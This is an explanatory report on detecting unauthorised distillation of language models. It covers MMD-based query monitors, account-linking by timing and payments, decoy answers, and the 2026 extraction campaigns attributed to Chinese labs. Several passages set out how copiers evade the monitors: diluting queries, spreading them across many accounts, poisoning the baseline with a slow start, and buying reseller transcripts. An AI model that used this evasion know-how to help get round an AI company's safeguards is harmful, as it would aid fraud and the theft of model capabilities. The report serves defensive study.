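Liu and colleagues use the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares whole distributions. Comparing only the centres of the two clouds could miss a difference, because a window with half its questions about law and half about cookery could have the same centre as one in which every question lies somewhere in between.

MMD needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a batch X with m points and a batch Y with n points:

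MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first sum covers all pairs of different points within X, the second does the same for Y, and the third covers all pairs with one point from each batch. MMD² is the average similarity within X, plus the average similarity within Y, minus twice the average similarity between points in X and points in Y.

Take two tiny batches of single numbers, X = {0, 0.2} and Y = {1, 1.2}.

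| Pairs | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Within X | exp(−0.04) = 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Within Y | exp(−0.04) = 0.961 | 0.961 |
| Between X and Y | 0.368, 0.237, 0.527, 0.368 | 0.375 |

MMD² is 0.961 + 0.961 − 2 × 0.375, or about 1.17. If Y were {0.1, 0.3} instead, the average similarity between the batches would be 0.971 and MMD² would be about −0.02. Small negative values like this are normal for two batches from the same source, because the formula averages zero in that case.

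The real detector applies the same formula to embeddings. It averages four kernels, which treat points as similar at different distances, so it can detect both broad and fine changes in topic.

### A threshold from benign traffic alone

The detector needs no examples of copying. It draws two random batches from a pool of past benign queries, computes MMD² between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The scores show how much benign batches differ from each other by chance. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these scores.

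The detector compares each new window with 20 benign batches of the same size and averages the results. It raises an alert if the average is above the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows, but in the main test the detector flagged only 0.3%. This is probably because the score of a new window averages 20 comparisons, while each calibration score is a single comparison, though this explanation is an inference and not a finding of the paper. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so benign windows rarely reach a threshold based on the more variable single scores.

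The formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In a comparison of two benign batches of equal size, a quarter of the variance comes from the sum within the new window, a quarter from the sum within the reference batch, and half from the sum between them. Averaging over 20 independent reference batches leaves the first quarter unchanged and divides the rest by 20. The variance falls to 0.25 + 0.75/20 = 0.29 of its former value, and the standard deviation to √0.29, or 54%. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, which equals about 3.1 of the smaller standard deviations. Only about 0.1% of benign windows would exceed that level.

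The paper's measurements fit this explanation. With one comparison instead of 20, the false-positive rate was 5.3%, close to the nominal 5%. It was 0.3% with five comparisons and 1.1% with ten. The detector effectively uses a much stricter threshold than "95th percentile" suggests, and a company that changed the number of comparisons would also change its false-positive rate.

### What the test found

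Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of query collections, each with one set of queries from a published copying method and one set of normal queries. For example, one pair contains generated medical questions and medical questions that real people asked a chatbot. For each pair, they built 50 windows of only normal queries, 50 of only copying queries, and 50 for each of four mixtures of the two. Every window had 1,500 queries, and they repeated everything with three random seeds.

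They ran six other detectors on the same windows, adapting each to use the same embeddings or text and to take its threshold from benign traffic. The table shows three of them. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of benign traffic, much like a count of standard deviations but across many measurements at once. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries.

| Detector | False positives | 5% copying | 10% copying | 25% copying | 100% copying |
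|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more windows than MMD when only 5% of the queries were meant to copy the model, but a company that checked 1,000 benign windows a day would get 142 false alarms from Mahalanobis distance and 3 from MMD.

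The comparison is slightly uneven because averaging gives MMD a stricter threshold than the others. MMD would probably still perform best at equal false-positive rates. On five of the pairs, lowering its threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at 5% copying from 74.4% to 83.6%, while false positives rose only from 0 to 1.6%.

PRADA did far worse with its original procedure, which assumes that the distances between benign queries follow a bell curve. It flagged 51.6% of benign text streams and 49.0% of copying streams, so it was about as accurate as random guessing. Distances between ordinary text queries evidently don't follow the bell curve that PRADA assumes for images.

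The average of 59.0% for MMD hides large differences between pairs.

| Copying queries | Normal queries | Detected at 5% | Detected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension questions in a fixed template | The same kind of questions without the template | 100% | 100% |
| Queries generated from Wikipedia text | Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% |
| Generated medical questions | Real medical questions | 46.7% | 100% |
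| Queries generated from Wikipedia text | Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Queries generated from Wikipedia text | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 4.0% | 51.3% |

The easiest pairs are easy to separate for reasons that have little to do with copying. The fixed template alone may be enough to separate the first pair, and almost any test could tell an encyclopedia from a film review. Similarly, the size of one web page in CICIDS2017 identified nearly every denial-of-service attack. The detector did worst where the copying queries most resembled the normal ones, and a careful copier would try to make its queries look normal.

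### Why dilution works so well

A copier's queries are easier to hide among a large number of benign ones. If p is the copier's share of the window and D is the MMD² between pure copying traffic and benign traffic, the expected score is:

Expected MMD² = p² × D

The share is squared, so a window with 5% copying has an expected score of only 1/400 of D, and one with 10% has 1/100. This helps explain why detection improves so sharply between 5% and 10%.

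Larger windows help because random variation in the score shrinks in proportion to the number of queries. On five of the pairs, with 5% copying, the detector caught 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. With 10% copying, those rates were 4.8% and 93.6%. The false positive rate stayed between 0 and 1.2%.

But if the copier's share halves, the window must be four times as large to give the same chance of detection. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million daily requests, or 0.1%, come from a copier. This is a fiftieth of the lowest share in the tests, so a window would need about 2,500 times as many queries, or 3.75 million. At that size, even a tiny change in what ordinary customers ask about could trigger an alert.

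The company can instead test each account separately, so that a copier's queries make up most of the window. An account that sends 50 queries a day takes 30 days to fill a window of 1,500. If the copier spreads the work over many accounts, as real campaigns do, it may have enough responses to copy the model before any one window is full.

A copier can also choose queries that resemble benign traffic. When Liu and colleagues tested this on one pair, detection became somewhat less reliable at low shares, but the copied model was less accurate.

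### A contaminated baseline

Like Kitsune, the detector needs a clean baseline. Liu and colleagues tested the detector without one by adding copying queries to the pool of past queries.

| Copying in the baseline | False positives | Detected at 5% copying | Detected at 10% copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

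The dilution formula accounts for these numbers. If the baseline contains a share c of copying, the expected score of a window becomes (p − c)² × D, which depends only on the size of the difference between the two shares. With 5% contamination, a window with 5% copying matches the baseline and almost always passes. A clean window differs from the baseline by 5 percentage points, so the detector flags it about as often as it would flag a window with 5% copying against a clean baseline. The measured rates are close, at 62.7% and 59.7%.

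Heavy contamination would therefore be hard to overlook, because most benign windows would trigger an alert. Contamination of 1% is more dangerous in practice because it halves detection at the 5% level without changing the false-positive rate, so the company gets no warning. The detector still caught every window that contained only copying, at every level of contamination. The researchers recommend starting from queries the company trusts, controlling what enters the pool later, and regularly checking the threshold against recent traffic.

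### From public datasets to real conversations

All of these tests use public datasets instead of production traffic. The normal queries in most pairs come from a single task, such as film reviews, while customers of a general-purpose model ask about many subjects. The datasets also don't change from week to week, so the tests can't measure drift. The 50 benign windows in each run are all sampled from the same held-out queries, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate days of traffic would be.

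Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, repeated the MMD test on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Khilar treated each IP address as an account and each week as a window, and set thresholds using data from earlier weeks. In some windows, Khilar replaced 50 real accounts with accounts controlled by a simulated copier, each sending about as many queries as a typical user.

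MMD's threshold was meant to give a 1% false alarm rate, but the actual rate was 11.6%. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that sent generated maths problems, 32% of those that sent generated programming tasks, and 1% of those that sent a broad mix of generated instructions. The copier held at least 14% of the accounts in each window, and the earlier tests suggested that detection would be almost perfect at that share.

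Drift is one reason for the difference. Another is that ordinary users often behave like a coordinated group. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send similar prompts from several accounts. A copying campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than every one of these benign groups.

This limits every detector that uses only the queries. Suppose a benign group that looks exactly like the campaign turns up independently in 20% of weeks. Such a detector must flag those weeks at the same rate as it catches the campaign. If the company tolerates false alarms in only 1% of weeks, the detector can catch the campaign at most 0.01/0.20 = 5% of the time.

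### Accounts that move together

Khilar also designed a detector that looks for groups of accounts. It represents the difference between each account's queries and last month's traffic as a vector. The vector's direction reflects which topics the account favours, and its length reflects how strongly it favours them. The detector then looks for accounts whose vectors point the same way, whatever their length. A copier who mixes ordinary questions into every account shortens the vectors but doesn't change their direction much.

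Khilar fixed the design and then tested it once on data from 17 later weeks. False alarms occurred in 1.9% of windows, compared with a nominal rate of 1%. The detector caught every campaign that sent only maths problems and 57% of those in which half the queries were ordinary. Another of Khilar's detectors caught 86% of the maths-only campaigns and none of the mixed ones.

In these experiments, evading detection could make the collected data much less useful for training. Khilar trained a small model on what each campaign would have collected and measured its accuracy on school maths problems. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an easily detected one. This loss occurred only in a model that couldn't already do the maths. A slightly larger model, which mainly had to learn the answer format, improved as much from inconspicuous queries as from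 the maths problems.

The results also reveal some serious weaknesses:

- **Honest evaluations look like copying.** Ten accounts that ran a standard maths test on the model triggered an alert in every week. A customer comparing models before buying one might do exactly this.
- **A slow start defeats the baseline.** When the campaign grew gradually during the weeks used for calibration, detection fell from 98% to 32%. NIST's warning about dynamic profiles describes the same problem.
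- **Small shares remain out of reach.** When the copier held 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. On a large service, even thousands of accounts may be a smaller share than that.

Khilar's detector is more useful once the company knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of them, it found 96% to 100% of all the accounts in the campaign, although this test assumed that the company knew the campaign's size.

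### Timing, labels and decoys

An AI company can observe more than query text. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which each request arrived and its answer ended. A campaign usually runs its accounts through a smaller number of worker programs. Each program waits for one answer before sending the next request, so the accounts take turns.

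Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts, and each account is busy 20% of the time. The variance of one account's activity is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the variances of all 40 sum to 6.4. If the accounts belonged to independent users, the number busy at any moment would also have a variance of 6.4, and the ratio of that variance to the sum would be 1. If the eight workers never pause, exactly eight accounts are always busy, so the variance of that number and the ratio are both 0. Real workers pause between requests, so their ratio falls somewhere between 0 and 1.

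This method works best as a follow-up to another alarm. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, it ranked the rest using 20 minutes of traffic. A random remaining member ranked above a random outside account at least 92% of the time, even among thousands of real accounts. Without any known accounts to start from, the method failed to find one common type of campaign in real traffic. It also can't tell copying from legitimate business, and one of the groups it linked was a simulated company that spread its work over several keys.

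Supervised classifiers are another option, but they need labelled examples of copying, which are scarce. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, generated synthetic sessions of eight kinds of misuse, including copying, and trained a classifier on them. It scored 0.993 out of 1 on a measure close to average precision when Lee compared its output with the true labels. The same classifier scored only 0.313 against the kind of labels a real safety team would have, which are late, incomplete and sometimes wrong. A company that tested a good classifier against its own records might conclude that it doesn't work. The high score is also weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on real traffic, because it only had to learn the patterns Lee had built into the simulation.

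Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, included MMD, PRADA and SEAT in a benchmark of ten defences and six copying methods. They found that how well a defence works depends on the attack. They decided against a single overall score because the defences have different goals. Some detect copying, while others make the answers less useful for training or leave a mark in the copied model.

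A company can also respond to suspicion without blocking anyone. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) add a short mention of an obscure and fairly useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to the answers in a suspicious session. Some copying programs choose their next question from the topics in earlier answers, so they waste queries on these decoys. This reduced the copied model's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average.

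Hand-written rules, rather than a baseline, trigger the decoys. Each query starts with a score of 0.20. It gains 0.15 if it is at least eight tokens long, up to 0.15 for words such as "explain" or "which", and up to 0.35 as the session goes on. The decoys start when the score passes 0.6. With the settings for a copier who plans 1,000 queries, a session of ordinary questions beginning with "Explain" would pass 0.6 at about the 143rd question. A diligent medical student could easily ask that many, but would only see an irrelevant remark at the end of a correct answer.

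## The model-copying campaigns reported in 2026

The simulated copier in Khilar's main tests controlled 50 accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 used thousands of accounts, and in some campaigns the average account sent only a few requests a day. To find a campaign like that, a company has to work out which accounts are connected.

### Ordinary and unauthorised distillation

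Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to answer them in the same way. The student can be much smaller and cheaper to run. For example, a company could have its own large model sort 100,000 support emails by topic, then train a small model on the results to sort future emails.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, also rely on distillation. LawAI, a legal research institute, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, as calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating such models.

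Unauthorised distillation uses the same method without permission from the teacher model's owner. The companies object to it partly because it gives a competitor some of the benefit of expensive research for little more than the price of the requests. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs must reach it through resellers. Many resellers' accounts depend on false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys.

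Anthropic's other main objection is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because some safeguards, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, run outside the model and have little effect on the ordinary answers that the copy learns from. But whoever copies the model can still add their own safeguards. Anthropic also supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation lets Chinese labs catch up despite them.

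### Four disclosures

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges (requests and their replies) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools, while DeepSeek had Claude reason through problems and grade answers.

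In a June 10 letter to two US senators, Anthropic attributed a larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models. The operators generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

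In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was again the largest, with over 151 million exchanges from May to July. Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Both companies had also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. The customers thought they were using a Moonshot or DeepSeek model.

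Two of the seven had ways to collect other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it did so to record what the reseller's customers asked.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task. Activity began at a low volume on July 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. On July 24 and 25, OpenAI observed 16,000 requests with a similar extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. It then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and stopped the campaign by July 28.

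OpenAI attributed a core part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot, but it doesn't know whether all the operators worked for the same organisation. It also wrote that the attempts were "not necessarily successful" (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

### Two different counts for Alibaba

Anthropic's June and September figures for Alibaba's accounts do not match. In the June letter, Anthropic counted almost 25,000. The September report describes two main pools of accounts but gives a size only for the first, nearly 5,000. It says that more than 3,500 accounts took part at the campaign's peak, and it doesn't explain the difference from the June figure.

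The second pool may have contained most of the 25,000 accounts. Anthropic may also have decided later that some of the accounts belonged to somebody else. They would have been easy to misattribute, because Alibaba's operators used the same resale networks as other companies, and some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

The two exchange totals can both be right if the campaign grew quickly. The letter's 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days average 640,000 a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, the operators would have had to send at least another 122 million in the 56 days after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, which fits the reported peak of nearly 3 million a day. Alternatively, Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it sent the letter.

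### Why a limit on each account would not work

The simplest defence would be to flag any account that sends too many requests. The table shows why this fails.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July spike | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | 2 |
| Moonshot's forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
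| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |

These are averages, and some accounts must have sent more. But a student working on one essay can easily send more than six requests in an evening, and OpenAI's suspicious users sent about four each in two days. No volume limit could separate accounts like these from honest ones. A limit of three requests a day would stop most honest customers from finishing a conversation, but it would still let through about half of Moonshot's forwarded requests if Moonshot had spread them evenly.

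Alibaba's operators were much less discreet. Even so, the developer in the SesameOp example made 600 connections a day with a coding assistant, so a limit low enough to stop an account with 860 would probably also affect some heavy users.

Request limits make copying more expensive because operators need more accounts. With a cap of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba's operators would have needed 30,000 accounts, instead of about 3,500, to send 3 million requests in one day.

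Comparing each account with its own past does not help much either, because accounts that resellers open have no earlier legitimate use.

### The signals that companies look for

Anthropic's reports name several signals, and each of them also has innocent explanations.

| Signal | In a copying campaign | In honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt structure | Many accounts send variations of one prompt | A company's software builds every request from a template |
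| Narrow focus | Most requests concern one valuable skill, such as coding | A software company mostly asks about code |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts start, stop or take turns together | Colleagues keep the same office hours |
| Shared payment methods | One card pays for many accounts | An employer pays for its staff |
| Request metadata | Technical details connect accounts to each other or to a lab | Many people use the same software |
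| Partners' observations | Another company finds the same actor on its platform | Many honest customers use several AI services |

Request metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as its source address, time and client software. Anthropic doesn't specify which metadata it used.

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that looks harmless by itself, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with clear reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might want the same thing. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same skill arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

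Some of these signals would not have worked against Moonshot's forwarded requests. The requests came from real customers asking their own questions, so they probably did not share a template or have a narrow focus. Statistical tests that compare queries with ordinary traffic would detect little, so an investigator would have to rely on the accounts and the connections they used.

### How weak signals become strong ones

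Weak evidence from timing can add up quickly. Suppose a service has a million accounts, and each sends its first request of the day at a random minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,440 chance of starting in the same minute. One match is almost no evidence that two accounts are linked, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and about 350 million of those would match by chance on any given day. But each additional day of matching divides the number of pairs expected to match by chance by 1,440.

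| Days in a row on which two accounts start in the same minute | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 347 million |
| 2 | 241,000 |
| 3 | 167 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

After four days, a matching pair is probably not a coincidence. But real accounts don't start at random minutes. Many scheduled programs run at midnight, so repeated matches at 00:00 mean very little, while matches at 02:13 one day and 04:51 the next are much harder to explain as coincidence.

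A link like this suggests that one person or program controls both accounts, but not that anybody is copying the model. For that, investigators have to combine it with other signals. Take another invented case, in which 2,200 accounts send prompts like the data-analyst one, and 200 of them belong to a campaign:

| Accounts that remain | Campaign | Honest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send similar prompts | 200 | 2,000 | 9% |
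| Also share a payment card with at least ten others in the group | 180 | 60 | 75% |
| Also send requests day and night | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The 60 honest accounts in the second row belong to the staff of three companies. Two work only in office hours, but the third has 20 accounts that test AI models overnight. More evidence of the same kind won't distinguish the third company from the campaign, so someone still has to investigate it before banning anyone.

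The second step excludes the 20 campaign accounts with separate cards. Investigators can look for them afterwards through other links, such as a source address they share with the 180. OpenAI's investigation grew in broadly this way, from about 4,000 users to more than 15,000 with related prompts. Khilar's simulations also suggest that this stage is easier than the first.

Investigators can link unrelated accounts by chaining one link to another. If accounts A and B share a payment card, and B and C share a source address, C may belong to an unrelated customer of the same reseller. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. They may be breaking Anthropic's rules on regional access, but most of them are not copying a model. In February, Anthropic described one resale network that ran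 more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

### From a group of accounts to a company

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. When Anthropic banned the first Alibaba pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation and then act against all of it at once.

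The published evidence for these attributions varies in strength. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. If those matches are as specific as they sound, they are good evidence that employees were involved. Millions of exchanges through hundreds of accounts are also hard to explain as a private project, though one employee's use of Claude would not show that the employer had organised a campaign.

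For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts, then compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. Anthropic also observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This switch is weak evidence of copying, since many honest customers also move to a new model on the day it comes out.

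Resellers serve several labs, so investigators can correctly link an account to a campaign but misidentify who sent a particular request. The totals for each company are therefore less certain than the existence of the networks.

### What the US agencies recommend

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI supported the companies' accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). According to the agencies, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

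The advisory recommends three measures. The first is better detection, for which it suggests several things to monitor:

- **Subscription-to-usage ratios.** A subscription has a fixed monthly price and usually serves one person. If a person normally sends 40 requests a day, a subscription that a team of 20 shares might send 800.
- **Immediate maximum use.** A newly opened account reaches its usage limit almost at once, while most new customers start slowly.
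- **Company-scale traffic.** A single account sends as much as a whole business would.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, including use around the clock without idle periods, coordinated pools of accounts and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

The volume-based measures might well have caught Alibaba's accounts at their peak, but would have missed accounts that sent six requests a day. They would also flag some honest customers. A customer may subscribe because they have a deadline that evening, and a coding agent can work all night. As more companies use such agents, constant traffic will become a weaker sign of copying.

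The second measure is to make the answers suspected copiers receive less useful for training, for example by quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. A copier may not notice at once and so has less reason to open new accounts, although the advisory warns that some campaigns check the quality of the answers to detect such changes. An honest customer who triggers a false alarm may not notice either and, unlike a blocked customer, who can complain, may get worse answers for weeks. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because otherwise their test results could be wrong.

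The third measure is for AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare their findings. Campaigns spread their requests over several of these services, partly so that no single service receives enough traffic to detect the campaign.

The advisory has at least one problem with its dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The error is a reason not to rely on the list's details, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

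### How an anomaly becomes a shared indicator

AI companies can share indicators, the specific traces that a known actor leaves, but they cannot simply share anomaly detectors, because each detector's baseline describes one company's customers.

Suppose a company notices 300 accounts that take turns sending requests, and its investigators confirm that they belong to a copying campaign. The investigators find that the accounts share eight payment cards, a range of source addresses and an unusual sentence at the start of each prompt. They then search ordinary traffic for these traces. The address range belongs to a commercial privacy service with 5,000 honest users, so they leave it out. The cards and the sentence match almost no other accounts, so the company shares them, and a second company searches its own accounts for them.

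From then on, the indicator works as a signature. The second company needs no baseline or window of 1,500 queries, since one request containing the sentence is enough for a match. Even a campaign that sends four requests per user can therefore be easy to find once somebody knows what to look for. If OpenAI received, say, 100 million requests a day, 8,000 suspicious ones would be 0.008% of the total, far too small a share for the distribution tests that Liu and colleagues studied. A text search could find all of them if they really contained the same text.

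Indicators also share the weaknesses of signatures. A copier can evade them by rewording the sentence or buying new cards. Alibaba's operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. A home IP address listed as an indicator may be useless the next day, and could lead another company to suspect the household that uses it. Companies therefore still need anomaly detection to find the next version of the campaign.

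OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to work together against distillation, according to *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026). They coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and OpenAI shared its July findings there and with the US government. Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make it harder for competitors to share such information and has asked Congress to make it easier, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

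Sharing indicators makes it harder to tell how much of the evidence is independent. In February, Anthropic cited as support that partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. That is strong support if the partners found the actors by themselves. If they found them by searching for Anthropic's indicators, they confirmed that the same cards or prompts appeared on their platforms too, but did not independently establish who was behind them.

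### What the accused say, and what outsiders can check

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware, but the joint advisory states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Anthropic's September report doesn't clearly support the advisory's claim. It says Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Claude Opus models, and it names only Zhipu as targeting Fable. The agencies may have had other sources.

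Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published a reply from an outside expert the next day. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who attributes the accusation to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and points out that distillation is common in the industry. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, likewise calls distillation a widely accepted technique that American labs are presenting as a threat to national security.

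Both are right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees. It objects to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission, which neither of them addresses. Tian is also not neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime too.

Nathan Lambert, an American who works on open models, argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that these campaigns should be called jailbreaking or abuse, because calling them distillation could lead to rules that harm legitimate research. The distinction is also useful for detection, because a company can look for false identities and coordinated accounts without having to decide what a customer will later do with the answers.

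Music publishers are suing Anthropic for allegedly copying song lyrics to train Claude without a licence, which Anthropic defends as fair use. The lawsuit is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is consistent with its own conduct, but not to whether Alibaba's operators opened the accounts.

The more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the accusations. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published request logs from the campaigns. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It also didn't give a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

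Anthropic's September report lists domains and network addresses for some other operations, such as a network of fake dating apps, but none for the distillation campaigns. It is reasonable to withhold some evidence, because logs contain customers' private conversations and a detailed account of the signals would help copiers evade detection. But an independent auditor could examine a sample of the logs in confidence and report whether they support the attribution.

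The accusations are still fairly credible. Two competing companies and three government agencies have described similar methods, and Anthropic's figures are specific enough to embarrass the company if they proved false. The weakest parts are the exact totals and the claims about which company was behind each request. The evidence published so far also can't show how much the copied answers improved any particular Chinese model.

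### Can detection stop the practice?

In Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Uren argues that the US government won't be able to stop distillation. He describes a large grey market that sells access to American models in China. Suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and some agents travel to poorer countries to recruit people who can pass identity checks in person. Ordinary customers pay for this market, and the resellers keep records of their conversations, which they can sell to AI labs as a by-product. Uren concludes that resellers will adapt to anything short of a complete ban on access.

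He is writing mainly about government action, but the argument also applies to detection by AI companies. If a lab buys transcripts from a reseller, as SenseTime did from data vendors, it doesn't need to send any requests itself, and the AI company sees only ordinary people asking ordinary questions. War on the Rocks makes the broader point that even a legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

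Detection can still reduce how much a copier gets. A lab that depends on bought transcripts can't choose the questions, and it may need many transcripts to cover a difficult skill. Khilar's simulations showed that avoiding detection can also make the collected data less useful for training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that copiers collected much less data after the company introduced new defences, including a classifier.

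A defence at one company can also push copiers towards another. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up when Fable's safeguards made the results worse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they considered the safeguards on both weaker.

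## Anthropic's October 2026 classifier and the customers it may block by mistake

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic announced new defences against distillation, including a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Copiers value this hidden record of the model's work more than the answers, because it contains steps the answers leave out. Anthropic encrypts it, so copiers have to get Claude to reveal it.

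According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts and screens requests with the classifier. It also restricts persistent abusers by banning their accounts, capping their use and charging them for blocked requests.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic estimates that copiers now extract 90% to 99% less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower", an equivalent range. Anthropic also puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1% and has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. Neither newspaper reports how Anthropic arrived at any of these figures, and Anthropic calls the evidence for the drop "early".

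Bans are easy to count, but the fall in harvested data is much harder to measure because Anthropic can only count extraction that it recognises. Suppose copiers used to take a billion reasoning tokens a day, all of which Anthropic noticed, and now take 20 million that it notices and 100 million by a new route that it doesn't. The measured fall would be 98%, but the real one would be 88%. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, usefully describes the fall as a reduction in suspected extraction.

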